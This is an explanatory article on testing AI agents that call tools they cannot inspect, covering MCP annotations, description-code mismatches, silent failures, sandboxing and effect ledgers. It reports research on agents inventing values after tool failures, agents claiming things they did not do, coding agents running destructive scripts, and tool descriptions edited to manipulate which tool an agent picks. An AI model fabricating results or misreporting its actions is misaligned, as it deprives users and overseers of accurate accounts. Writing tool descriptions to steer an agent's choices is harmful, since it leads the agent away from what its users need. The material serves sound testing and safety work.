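# AI agents and tools they cannot inspect: testing what agents expect, what they notice, and who is responsible for harm

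## What an agent can know about a tool before and after using it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools and reading what they return. A tool is a program or service that the model can ask to run, such as a web search, a payment service or a shell command that deletes files. The model produces only text, so it can change things in the world only through tools. It usually has no access to a tool's code, so it relies on the tool's description before a call and the returned message afterwards, and either can be wrong about what the tool did. Anyone who tests an agent, or has to work out why an agent billed a client twice, needs to distinguish what the tool did from what the agent could have known about it.

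Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a server offer tools to any agent that connects to it. By July 2026, developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

### One call from start to finish

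In a hypothetical example, a freelance designer asks an agent to bill a client, Orla Brandt, 1,200 euros for work done in October. The designer's billing service offers a tool named `send_invoice`.

First, the harness (the software around the model that carries out its tool calls) fetches the service's list of tools and shows it to the model. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, each entry has a name, a prose description and an input schema, a machine-readable statement of the inputs the tool takes. An entry may also have an output schema and annotations, which are short flags about how the tool behaves. Here, "tool description" means the whole entry. For `send_invoice`, the prose description is "Sends an invoice to a customer by email", and the inputs are a customer number, an amount and a currency.

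The model now writes a request to call `send_invoice` with customer 118, amount 1200 and currency EUR. The model "never runs anything on its own" (Anthropic, *How tool use works*), so the harness passes the request to the billing service. The service's program creates an invoice record, queues an email, books 1,200 euros as owed and schedules a reminder for two weeks later. The service then returns a short text with an invoice number and the status "sent", which the harness adds to the conversation. The model reads this text and either requests another tool or, as here, tells the designer that the invoice has gone out.

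Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH*, write the same cycle in symbols. A tool is a set of four things, $t_i = \{n_i, d_i, p_i, e_i\}$: its name, its documentation, its parameters and the executable function. Given a user's query $q$, the model samples its next stretch of text $s$ from

$$P(s \mid q, (n_1, d_1, p_1), \dots, (n_k, d_k, p_k)).$$

If that text contains a call, the system computes $r_i = e_i(\mathrm{args}_i)$ and adds the call and $r_i$ to the model's context, and the model continues from there. The model does not condition on the function $e_i$ itself and has access to it only through $r_i$, the output for one set of inputs.

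The agent's knowledge can fail at two points. Before the call, it has to predict the effect from the description. "Sends an invoice to a customer by email" gives it reason to expect one email to Orla Brandt, but not a reminder two weeks later. After the call, it has to infer the effect from the result. The status "sent" might mean that the email arrived, that it left the server, or only that a program changed one word in a database. An informative result can make up for a poor description, as it would have here if the service had returned the date of the reminder. A good description can also help the agent interpret a terse result. When both lack detail, the agent is guessing, though its report to the designer may sound just as sure.

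### Result and effect

A call's result is what it returns, and its effect is what it changes in the world. Programmers call any change beyond returning a value a *side effect*, so the email to Orla Brandt is a side effect of `send_invoice` even though it is the tool's whole purpose. Writers on agents often use the phrase more narrowly, for changes that the caller had no reason to expect. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say a tool has *undeclared* side effects when its code produces effects that its description does not disclose ($\Psi_{\mathrm{act}} \nsubseteq \Psi_{\mathrm{claim}}$).

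The paper opens with the example of a tool that is described only as a weather query. It returns the correct weather, but its code also saves the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query through an analytics event. The developer may have had harmless reasons, such as improving later recommendations. An agent that checked the forecast against three other sources would not detect these effects, because the forecast is correct. The paper reports some kind of mismatch between description and code in 9.93% of the tools examined.

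A tool can also do what its designer intended and still appear to have failed. Suppose the billing service emails the invoice correctly, but the connection drops before its reply gets back. The harness then returns an error to the model. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives the usual form, a line of text such as "ConnectionError" with an error flag set to true. An agent that takes this error to mean the invoice wasn't sent will send Orla Brandt a second one.

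A tool call can also report success without doing what the agent asked. Stripe, a payments company, documents an example in *Send an invoice for manual payment*. In test mode the call sends no email, yet the system still issues an event named `invoice.sent`. The call returns an invoice object with dozens of fields. Stripe's sample object has timestamps for when an invoice was finalised, paid or voided, but none for when it was emailed. The clue is a field named `livemode` with the value false. A developer who has read the page knows this means that no email was sent, but an agent knows it only if whoever wrapped the call as a tool copied the warning into the description, or if the model retained Stripe's documentation from its training.

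Test mode is convenient for a developer trying things out, but it produces a *silent failure* when someone has connected an agent with the wrong key. A silent failure is a call that looks successful but returned a wrong result or did not do what the caller asked. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) defines the term more narrowly as a response with a success status whose content does not answer the request, and includes writes that the service ignored among its examples.

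Silent failures also occur in tools that only look things up. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent four nearly identical queries to a commercial people-search service. A search for people of seniority "vp" at companies in the size range "51,200" returned 28,417 records. With "vice_president" in place of "vp", it returned zero, which an agent could easily report as "there are no vice presidents at companies of this size". With the range typed as "51-200", it returned 160,884 records, the same number as with no size range, because the server had ignored the size condition. All four replies had the standard HTTP success code and no error field. A careful reader might be suspicious of the zero, but probably not of 160,884 plausible records.

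How well an agent infers what happened depends heavily on whether the reply marks the failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that, after a tool had failed, agents stated a value no tool had given them, or invented an excuse for not giving one, between a tenth and a quarter of the time, depending on the prompt. Their behavior depended almost entirely on whether the response signalled the failure, and agents that got a clear signal reported it honestly. MCP provides a field named `isError` for this signal, but the server's own code has to set it, and won't if it hasn't detected the failure. An output schema doesn't solve this either, because it lets the harness check that the status field contains a string, and "sent" passes that check even if the email was not sent.

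The fault may not be in the tool. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a tool collection called ToolUniverse, treats silent failure as a property of the whole chain from the agent, through the wrapper and programming interface, to the tool. A wrapper is code that adapts an existing service for agents. The billing service might correctly report an error that a badly written wrapper turns into an empty reply, which Anthropic's format accepts as a valid result if it has no error flag.

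### Undoing and repeating

Two more properties of an effect determine how much harm a wrong guess does. An effect is *reversible* if someone can restore the earlier state. The designer can cancel the invoice in the billing system, but once Orla Brandt has read the email, nobody can undo that. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing the files on people's computers. Among the reports of actual or demonstrated harm that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved damage that could not be fully repaired, 29% involved damage that took the user substantial effort to repair, and 31% involved damage that was easy to repair. These are cases that somebody thought worth reporting, so the figures describe bad outcomes, not agent use in general.

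A call is *idempotent* if making it several times leaves the same state as making it once. Setting an invoice's due date to 30 November is idempotent, but sending an invoice usually is not, so the dropped connection above is dangerous.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has annotations for some of this, which the project explained in a March 2026 post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). `readOnlyHint` means the tool changes nothing, `destructiveHint` means its changes destroy rather than add, `idempotentHint` means repeating a call with the same inputs is safe, and `openWorldHint` means the tool deals with outside parties. The defaults are pessimistic, so a client should assume that a tool without annotations makes changes, may destroy things, is unsafe to repeat and deals with outside parties. Many servers leave the annotations out, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

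None of the four flags covers reversibility. Sending an email adds something and destroys nothing, so a developer could truthfully set `destructiveHint` to false for `send_invoice`, even though no one can take back the email. A server can also set any of these flags falsely, so the protocol's maintainers call them hints and tell clients not to trust them unless they trust the server.

### Two kinds of opaque tool

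A tool is *opaque* if the agent cannot tell how the tool behaves from what the agent is shown. Hallinan and colleagues, who built a benchmark based on this idea, distinguish two sources of opacity.

*Documentation opacity* occurs when a tool behaves in a regular way that someone could describe, but the description is wrong or missing. `send_invoice` is an example, since one more sentence in its description would have disclosed the reminder after two weeks. These gaps usually arise because the people who know an old system never wrote down how it behaves, or because a programmer changed the code without updating the description. Occasionally someone leaves the gap on purpose.

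*Intrinsic opacity* is different because nobody could write the sentence missing from the tool's description. The standard examples are search engines, complex simulations and tools that contain their own language model. A search tool takes a simple string of words, but its results depend on which documents the index covers, how it splits them, whether the tool matches by keyword, and a ranking that even its makers cannot predict for every query. Hallinan and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two question-answering tools asked how long a person with flu is contagious. One, drawing on Reddit and a flu charity, answers five to seven days after symptoms appear. The other cites the *American Journal of Epidemiology* and adds the day before symptoms start, which is the part that matters to someone deciding whether to visit a grandparent.

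The two kinds of opacity have different remedies. Better writing fixes documentation opacity. But a description of a search engine can at most give general guidance on where the tool tends to do well or badly, and someone has to learn that by using it. Many real tools have both kinds of opacity.

### Why the model does not just read the code

Often a tool's code is on someone else's computer. In the protocol revision that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released in July, a call to a remote tool is an ordinary web request containing the tool's name and inputs. The program stays on the provider's machines, any of which may answer the request.

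In other cases the program is on the same machine, but only as compiled processor instructions, without its source code. A capable model can sometimes reverse-engineer these instructions, but doing so takes extra work.

The most common reason is simply that nobody shows the model the source code. Anthropic notes that the model receives only the schema and the result, even when the application's developer wrote the tool and runs it locally. A developer could paste the function into the description, but this would help less than it seems to, because a tool's behaviour is frequently spread over helper functions and calls to outside services, as Shi and colleagues found when they tried to recover the code behind MCP tools. The pasted code for `send_invoice`, for example, might well be four lines long and end in a request to a mail provider.

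Local scripts are an exception, because a coding agent can usually read one before running it, though it often doesn't. Zhong and colleagues gave four coding agents eleven tiny projects, each with 10 to 41 lines of code, in which a routine command such as a clean-up or a code check also did hidden damage. In three of the projects, the damage was visible in a single readable script. Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI failed to prevent it in all three. Codex asked the user for permission, but its prompt showed only the command and not its consequences. Among the eleven projects, the paper describes one in which Copilot read the scripts, foresaw the deletions and asked first, and one in which Claude Code took a compiled program apart and did the same. Newer models have since replaced those tested. Still, the failures do not seem to be explained by an inability to understand the code. In another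 project, Claude Code saw a list of the changed files after running the command, went back to the script and immediately recognised it as destructive.

Testing an agent that cannot inspect its tools follows the order of a tool call. A tester first establishes what the tools do, then finds out what the agent expects them to do, whether it notices when they behave differently, and how well its stated confidence about consequences matches what happens. Someone investigating an actual harm can then use these results to trace its causes and decide who is responsible.

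## Establishing what a tool really does

The `send_invoice` tool creates an invoice record, emails the customer, records the amount as owed and schedules a reminder. A tester needs this full list to score an agent's expectations about the tool. The tester can get it by reading the tool's code, by running the tool in a closed environment and recording every change, or by writing a simulated tool that does exactly what the tester has decided. The tool's description cannot serve as the list, because the tester is also checking whether the description is accurate.

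### What the annotations declare

Testers would have much less work if they could rely on the four MCP annotations, which flag tools as read-only, destructive, idempotent or open-world. The definitions are strict enough to check. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for C# programmers, defines a read-only tool as one that does not create, update or delete data "in any system". By that standard, the weather tool that saves each city in a usage history is not read-only, even though its user only wants to look something up.

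In the Model Context Protocol schema, the destructive and idempotent flags are meaningful only for tools that are not read-only. Web search counts as open-world, but an agent's own memory store does not. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the changes in the July 2026 revision, has no entry for the read-only, destructive, idempotent or open-world flags.

The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients (the programs that connect agents to servers) to distrust annotations from servers they don't trust. When developers first discussed the flags, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use a client could make of a flag it couldn't trust. The developers left each client to decide how much weight to give a flag, according to the Model Context Protocol project's March 2026 post. In practice, most clients trust a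 server because somebody installed it. A tester should therefore record the annotations as claims by the tool provider, next to the prose description, and check them like any other claim.

Many providers make no such claims. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 tools from 4,838 remote servers in the official MCP registry and found no annotations on 26.0% of them. One publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools and set all four flags on every one. Among the remaining tools, 47.2% had no annotations. Many of the flags that servers set are also uninformative. The destructive flag appeared on 65.8% of all tools but applied to only 12.9%, because most of the tools that carried it were marked read-only, which makes the flag meaningless.

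Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from 7,258 that run on the user's own machine and were published through the software registry npm. Of the 400, 195 started, and 58.8% of the 2,766 tools they offered had no annotations. The figure was 41.5% in a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, so testers who look only at well-known servers will get too favourable an impression. Among the randomly drawn servers that offered any tools, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none. Developers apparently decide whether to add annotations once per server, not tool by tool.

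One survey covers hosted services and the other covers locally run programs, so their percentages needn't agree. Neither survey checked whether the flags were accurate, which would have required reading the tools' code or running them.

### Defining a mismatch

Shi and colleagues, at Fudan University, give an exact definition of description-code inconsistency. They treat a tool as a pair $T = (D, C)$. $D$ is the description that the model sees, consisting of the name, the input schema and the prose but not the annotations, and $C$ is the code. $\Phi_{\mathrm{claim}}$ is the functionality that the description states or implies, and $\Phi_{\mathrm{act}}$ is the functionality that the code provides. $\Psi_{\mathrm{claim}}$ and $\Psi_{\mathrm{act}}$ are the effects that the description discloses and the effects that the code produces. Then

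$$\mathrm{DCI}(T) := (\Phi_{\mathrm{claim}} \neq \Phi_{\mathrm{act}}) \lor (\Psi_{\mathrm{act}} \nsubseteq \Psi_{\mathrm{claim}}).$$

A tool's functionality has to match its description exactly, so a tool that does more or less than its description states is inconsistent. Its effects only have to stay within what the description discloses. If a description warns that the tool may write a log file and the code never writes one, that alone does not make the tool inconsistent.

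The study divides inconsistency into seven subtypes, four concerning functionality and three concerning effects, and illustrates all of them with a file-search tool.

| Subtype | Condition | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | $\Phi_{\mathrm{claim}} \subset \Phi_{\mathrm{act}}$ | "Search local files by name" | Searches local files and cloud storage |
| Overclaimed functionality | $\Phi_{\mathrm{act}} \subset \Phi_{\mathrm{claim}}$ | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches local files only |
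| Misclaimed functionality | $\Phi_{\mathrm{claim}} \cap \Phi_{\mathrm{act}} = \emptyset$ | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous functionality | No unique $\Phi_{\mathrm{claim}}$ | "Process local files" | Searches local files by name |
| Resource overconsumption | An undisclosed effect costs more than a threshold $\tau$ | "Search local files by name" | Indexes the whole disk, then searches |
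| State mutation | An undisclosed effect changes lasting state | "Search local files by name" | Gives everyone full access to the folder, then searches |
| Data leakage | An undisclosed effect sends sensitive data outside | "Search local files by name" | Searches, then uploads the query |

The subtypes overlap. A tool that searches cloud storage without disclosing it also sends the file name to an outside service, which looks like data leakage. Shi and colleagues let a tool have both kinds of problem but count it under one primary subtype, so the shares they report depend partly on that choice.

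One real tool's description offered local weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates. Another real tool submitted orders to a trading exchange. According to its description, the user had to approve each order first, but the code submitted orders directly. An agent that relied on this description could reasonably use the tool more freely, expecting the user to check each order.

Applying the definition takes judgment even when the code is clear. The description "Sends an invoice to a customer by email" probably implies that the billing service will record the money as owed, since that is what an invoice is for, but probably not that it will send a reminder two weeks later. The tester should settle such questions before running the agent, so that the agent's behaviour doesn't influence the answers.

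### Reading the code

Reading a tool's code can reveal behaviour that no test triggers. Suppose `send_invoice` also notified a tax adviser about any invoice above 10,000 euros. A hundred trial invoices for 1,200 euros would never show this, but reading the code would.

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes automating such reading with static analysis, which examines a program without running it and considers every way it could run. In the paper's example, a tool's description is "Writes `content` to file at `path`", but its code first sends the tool's name and the content's size to a metrics module. Static analysis can find both effects, but it can't determine whether the file write is harmless, because the agent supplies the path only when it calls the tool. That path could point to a test in the user's project or to the user's command-line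 settings. Since the analysis shows what a tool *could* do, a tester who treated every possible effect as an actual one would reject many harmless tools.

Static analysis also cannot compare code with a description in ordinary English. Shi and colleagues' DCIChecker uses a language model for that comparison.

The checker starts by collecting the code a tool reaches. It recognises four common ways of registering a tool in Python, and extracts the tool's description and the function where the tool begins. It then follows that function's calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep, and leaves out general-purpose libraries such as those for arithmetic. It lists sensitive operations separately, including network requests, file deletions and reads of environment variables (settings that often contain secret keys). The three-level limit loses little code, because about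 85% of the call chains the team measured ended within two levels, and fewer than 5% of the calls leaving the third level led to more of the project's own code.

Next, the checker gives the description and the collected code to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two separate queries, one asking whether they are consistent and the other whether they are *inconsistent*. The questions are logically equivalent, but language models' answers tend to follow the framing of a question. A model may overlook a subtle difference when asked to confirm a match, or exaggerate a trivial one when asked to find a mismatch. Both queries include the seven subtypes and require a label with reasons.

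If the two labels are identical, the checker accepts them. If they differ, even only in the subtype of "inconsistent", the checker sends the model both sets of reasons in a third query and requests a final label. This arbitration query instructs the model to review the code and description for itself before considering either argument, and to separate significant violations from nitpicks.

Shi and colleagues tested each question alone on 400 real tools to find out which parts mattered. They had labelled the tools by hand, 197 of them as inconsistent. *Recall* is the share of inconsistent tools that a method finds, and *precision* is the share of its alarms that are correct.

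| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Asking only whether they agree | 96% | 47% |
| Asking only whether they disagree | 79% | 100% |
| Both questions, with arbitration | 96% | 97% |

Pasting a tool's code and description into a chat and asking whether they match is the method in the first row, and on these figures it would miss about half of the mismatches. Conventional security scanners are no substitute for this check. Semgrep, a widely used one, flagged only 5 of the 197 inconsistent tools, because it looks for unsafe code and does not compare code with a description.

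The team had drawn these 400 tools at random from a larger run, in which the full checker examined 2,214 servers. It extracted 19,200 tools, of which 2,170 had no description. One likely reason is that the Python software kit can take a tool's description from a comment in the code, so if the programmer writes no comment, the tool is published without a description. The checker flagged 1,907 of the remaining 17,030 tools, or 11.20% of those with a usable description and 9.93% of all those extracted. The flagged tools came from 775 servers, or 35% of the total. Overclaimed functionality was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of cases, and undeclared side effects made up 24.8%.

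Just 183 servers, each with three or more inconsistent tools, accounted for 60% of all cases. On servers with several inconsistent tools, about two-thirds of those tools had the server's most common subtype of inconsistency, perhaps because one team had written them all in the same way. When a tester finds one undisclosed upload, the server's other tools are a good place to look for more.

The 97% figure overstates the checker's recall on the whole collection. The hand-labelled sample contained 200 tools that the checker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, and the labellers found 8 mistakes in the first group and 5 in the second. But the checker passed 15,123 tools in the whole collection, about eight times as many as it flagged, so each missed tool in the sample represents about eight times as many tools as each correctly flagged one. At the sample's error rates, the checker would have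 found about 1,830 inconsistent tools and missed about 380. Its recall would then be roughly 83%, and about 13% of the tools with a description would be inconsistent. Because this estimate rests on only five missed tools, the recall could be anywhere from about 68% to 94%.

When used alone, the suspicious question looks much worse after the same correction. It raised 53 false alarms in the sample, at least 45 of them on tools that the full checker had passed. Over the whole collection, that would mean around 3,400 or more false alarms, compared with about 2,200 real inconsistencies.

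The study covers only servers written in Python, which make up nearly 40% of working MCP servers. The checker also never runs a tool, so it can't observe behaviour that depends on a configuration file or on another service's reply. Some faults are also outside the server's code. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) distinguishes faults in a server's own code from faults in the software kit it uses and in the language model. Its study of bug reports covers only the server's code, but still identified 407 reports related to MCP. Someone who reads the code of a correct server built on a faulty kit will reach the wrong conclusion about what the tool does.

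### Running the tool and recording every change

The tester can instead run the tool in a sandbox, a closed environment where a program can reach only what the tester allows. The tester copies the files and databases, makes one call to the tool while logging all network traffic, and then compares the new state with the copy.

For `send_invoice`, this would mean running the billing program with a test database and a mail server that accepts messages without delivering them. After the call, the mail server holds one email. The database has a new invoice, 1,200 euros booked as owed, and a new row in a table of scheduled jobs. This record of changes is complete, but it doesn't show that the scheduled job will send a second email. To find that out, the tester has to work out what the job will do, or move the sandbox's clock forward two weeks and watch.

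A sandbox supplies the details that static analysis leaves open. Adam and colleagues explain that it can intercept an effect just before it happens, when the actual file path is available. They use this to block forbidden effects, but a tester could use the same interception point to log effects. They put a small sandbox around each operation that has an effect, not one large sandbox around the server, because a server may handle several requests at once. A tester who records changes for a whole server has a similar problem, and should make one call at a time or have a way to tell which call caused which change.

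The recording covers only the inputs that the tester tried, so it would miss the tax adviser in the earlier example. If the tool contains a language model, the same input may produce something different next time, so one recording establishes little. Isolation can also change the tool's behaviour. A program without network access may stop at its first failed request and never get to its later effects, but if the tester allows access, the test may send emails to real customers. Stand-in services avoid both problems, but the tester has to guess how the real services would reply.

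Often the tool won't run. Of the 400 servers Afsar sampled, 150 failed to complete the opening exchange of messages, 53 needed credentials and 2 were no longer available as packages. Afsar tried each server once and repaired none, so a tester who retried or repaired them could get more working. The test showed only that the remaining 195 could start and list their tools, not that they could carry out a task such as a payment.

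Many other tools cannot be installed. By Afsar's count, 49.7% of the 24,135 servers in the registry in August 2026 existed only as hosted services. An outside tester cannot read such a tool's code or run it in a sandbox unless the provider publishes the code or supplies a copy. The tester can make calls from a trial account and check what changed there, which would reveal a duplicate invoice but not an analytics event inside the provider's own systems. Trofimov and Novikov point out that booking a flight is a single operation for the caller, but the provider carries it out in many steps that the caller cannot see.

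Published code helps a tester only if the provider is running that version. Adam and colleagues would use remote attestation, which checks that the program on the server matches the code someone analysed. Without this check, the tester's findings about a hosted tool may stop being true whenever the provider updates it.

### Building a simulated tool with an effect ledger

A tester who writes the tool knows its effects in advance. A simulated `send_invoice` can have the same name, input schema and description as the real one and return the same kind of message, but it changes only an imaginary billing system. It records every effect for the tester in an *effect ledger* that the agent cannot see.

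Trofimov and Novikov's notation for cataloguing failures in longer workflows is a good basis for such a ledger, because it separates events in the world from the information the calling software has about them. An entry $\mathrm{externalize}(q, e)$ means that action $q$ produced effect $e$. An entry $\mathrm{observe}(a, s)$ means that, on the information available to the caller, attempt $a$ has status $s$ (confirmed, failed or unknown). Other entries record which attempts belong to the same intended operation and whether a later action neutralised an effect. An effect *survives* if it happened and nothing neutralised it.

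Suppose the connection drops during the first attempt to bill Orla Brandt. The agent tries again, then finds two invoices in the billing system and cancels one.

| Action | Effects in the ledger | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Send invoice, first attempt | Invoice 411 created, email sent, 1,200 euros booked, reminder scheduled | Connection error |
| Send invoice, second attempt | Invoice 412 created, email sent, 1,200 euros booked, reminder scheduled | "sent", invoice 412 |
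| Cancel invoice 411 | Invoice 411 cancelled, 1,200 euros taken off the books | "cancelled" |

The ledger shows that two emails and two reminders remain, so in two weeks Orla Brandt will get a reminder about an invoice that no longer exists. The messages in the last column suggest that the agent recovered cleanly. A tester who checked only the billing system's list of invoices would probably miss the problem too, because the list is correct.

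For the ledger to be trustworthy, the tool should write each entry when the effect occurs, before it returns anything, so that a deliberately dropped connection doesn't lose the entry too. The ledger must also be somewhere the agent cannot reach, which takes some care with coding agents because they can open any file in their working folder.

A simulated tool also lets the tester choose how the description is wrong. Shi and colleagues created known mismatches from 280 real tools with accurate descriptions. For each tool, a language model proposed three inconsistent versions and a human expert picked the best, giving 40 examples of each subtype of mismatch. A tester can use the same procedure to make pairs of tools, one described accurately and the other inaccurately, and see whether the agent treats them differently.

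A simulated tool has only the effects its author thought of, and planted mismatches may be easier to spot than natural ones. When DCIChecker checked only whether description and code agreed, it found 92% of planted inconsistencies but 47% of real ones. An agent that does well on planted mismatches could likewise do much worse on real ones.

Invented descriptions can also be unrealistic, by being more or less repetitive than real ones. Afsar compared the descriptions of real tools with those in BFCL and UltraTool, two artificial collections that researchers use to test how well models call tools. After removing exact duplicates, Afsar found a close match elsewhere in the same collection for 16.7% of the BFCL tools, 2.8% of the real tools and 0.3% of the UltraTool ones.

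A tester can reduce these problems by copying a real tool's description and return messages word for word, and by basing the simulated effects on its code or a sandbox recording. If only the provider can inspect a hosted tool, the tester has to guess its hidden effects. The ledger is then accurate about the simulation, and the test shows how the agent would behave if the real tool worked as simulated.

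## Finding out what the agent expects a tool to do

Suppose the agent bills Orla Brandt and doesn't tell the designer about the reminder that `send_invoice` schedules. It may not have known about the reminder, or it may have foreseen it and thought it too minor to mention. The effect ledger is the same in both cases, but a better tool description would help only in the first. To tell them apart, a tester has to find out what the agent expected `send_invoice` to do when it made the call.

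A tester can ask the agent to list the changes it expects the tool to make. The tester can also edit one part of the tool's description and see what the agent does differently, or watch whether the agent takes precautions such as asking the user to confirm. Each method can mislead, so it is safer to combine them.

### Asking for a list of changes

The tester pauses the agent after it writes a tool call but before the harness runs it, and asks the agent to list every change the call will make in any system, including later changes. If the question is vaguer, such as "what will this tool do?", the agent may just repeat the tool's description.

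The tester then compares the agent's list with the real one, taken from the effect ledger or a sandbox recording. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark built on business software, compares the whole environment before and after a task, so it also catches changes to records unrelated to the task.

Suppose the agent foresees three changes and `send_invoice` makes four:

| Change | Agent foresaw it | Tool made it |
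|---|---|---|
| Invoice record created | Yes | Yes |
| Email sent to Orla Brandt | Yes | Yes |
| PDF copy saved in the designer's folder | Yes | No |
| 1,200 euros booked as owed | No | Yes |
| Reminder scheduled | No | Yes |

Let $F$ be the set of changes the agent foresaw and $M$ the set the tool made. Two changes are in both sets, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap M|}{|F|} = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap M|}{|M|} = \frac{2}{4}.$$

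The agent was right about two thirds of what it predicted, and it predicted half of what happened. Researchers often combine these two fractions into a single score, F1, which is $2|F \cap M| / (|F| + |M|)$, or 4/7 here (about 0.57).

Low recall is usually more worrying than low precision, because harm tends to come from changes nobody foresaw. But an agent can raise its recall by listing everything a billing service might do, so the tester should always report precision too. Both scores also depend on how the tester counts changes, so the tester should settle the list of changes before seeing any answers. If the tester treats creating the invoice and booking the money as one change, the tool makes three changes instead of four, and recall rises from 1/2 to 2/3 for the same answer. Tools that change nothing need a separate count, because calculating their recall would mean dividing by zero.

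Asking can also change what the tester is trying to measure. An agent asked about side effects may then act more carefully than it otherwise would. The tester can avoid this by copying the conversation, asking the question in the copy and letting the original continue.

A harder problem is that the agent may come up with its answer only when asked, without having considered it when deciding to make the call. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), two government institutes, ran a common set of scenarios on three agents with MCP-based tools and found mismatches between what the agents claimed and what they did. A good list of effects therefore shows that the agent can foresee them when asked, but not that it considered them before making the call.

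### Editing the description

A tester can avoid relying on the agent's account of itself by keeping the tool's code fixed and editing one part of its description. For `send_invoice`, the tester could add "Schedules a reminder after 14 days" and see whether the agent starts telling the designer about the reminder. If nothing changes, the agent either already expected a reminder or ignored the sentence, and its list of the changes it foresees will often show which.

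Most published experiments of this kind measure which tool an agent picks. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 258 tasks that each came with one suitable tool and added a copy of that tool with an edited description. One edit added a sentence claiming that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and that agents should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of tests and the original in 10.5%. Combining several edits led to the copy being used more than 11 times as often as the original. The share of tests in which the model called at least one of the tools correctly stayed at about 80%, so the edits hardly affected its ability to use the tools.

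That sentence includes an instruction, so the model might have been obeying it. But a version that only called the tool the most effective function still won by 79.5% to 18.0%. The order of the tools also matters a great deal. When both descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of tests and the second in 13.6%. Faghih and colleagues therefore ran every pair in both orders, and anyone repeating such a test should do the same.

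An agent can pick a tool more often without expecting it to do anything different. An experiment in *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) comes closer to testing expectations, because in some trials one of the two tools could not do the job. The praise in this experiment contained no numbers, units or words about capability. Four kinds of this praise together raised a tool's share of picks by about 43 percentage points in two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini.

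Neither model ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language, with or without praise. But when a tool's numeric limit was too small for the task, praise raised the share of trials in which GPT-5.4-nano picked it from 16% to 51%. In the worst case, the task involved a 300 MB file, and the model chose between a tool limited to 5 MB and one limited to 2 GB. It picked the 5 MB tool in half of the trials without praise and in 80% with it. The description stated the limit every time, so the model failed to use information it had.

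Listing the limits as separate fields, with no sales text beside them, raised GPT-5.4-nano's correct picks from 49% to 88%. With ordinary prose and no praise, the model already chose correctly in 84% of trials, so most of the gain came from removing the praise. The two models tested were small and had to pick one tool from each pair, and a larger model might well compare the tools properly.

To find out which information about a tool agents rely on, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, scrambled tools' names, descriptions and explanations of inputs, alone or in combination. They built ten groups of five interchangeable services, such as weather forecasts, and measured how much each change shifted the distribution of a model's choices. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, scrambling both the descriptions and the explanations of inputs shifted 45% of the distribution. Scrambling only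 the names had smaller and less consistent effects, and scrambling only the explanations of inputs had the least effect.

Some preferences remained even when names, descriptions and input explanations were all gibberish. Training may be one source of them. Blankenstein and colleagues trained a small model further on text full of references to one language-identification service, and the model went from choosing that service 0.6% of the time to 12.8%. An agent may therefore have expectations about a well-known service that editing the description won't remove. A tester who wants to know what the description alone conveys should give the tool an invented name.

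Forshaw tested how editing a tool's name and description affects an agent's safety. The benchmark, FACADE, scores whether an agent reached the right outcome and, separately, whether it gathered the information it needed to justify its action. It covers 17 schemas and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A single such edit turned an agent from fully exploitable to fully compliant. The effect varied in size but appeared in all three companies' models. For two of the three companies, replacing a task's vocabulary with words from a different field, while keeping its structure, also changed safety outcomes significantly.

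Because the name and the description changed together, FACADE's result doesn't show which one the agents relied on. Separating their effects takes four versions of the tool, one for each combination of old or new name and old or new description.

### Watching for precautions

An agent that asks "shall I send this?" before calling `send_invoice` seems to expect that it can't undo the action. An agent that looks up the invoice before cancelling it seems to expect that cancelling the wrong one would matter. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) scores agents on this kind of behaviour with a benchmark called SafeActBench. It checks whether the evidence an agent established before a state-changing action supports that action, so an agent that cancels the right invoice by guessing would fail.

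The most detailed study of precautions is *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, in which Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) present EffectWorld, a simulated world where every tool has a declared effect. There are four types of effect, and each implies a rule of conduct:

| Effect | What the tool does | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes an answer from its inputs alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Don't call it if the answer is already known |
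| Read | Looks at stored information without changing it | Find events, get an order | Don't repeat it unless something has been written in between |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Move an event, add to a cart | Read the affected information first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Delete an event, send an email, place an order | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

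EffectWorld's category, unlike MCP's destructive flag, includes sending an email, because the recipient may have read it. This makes EffectWorld's definition more useful to a tester interested in harm.

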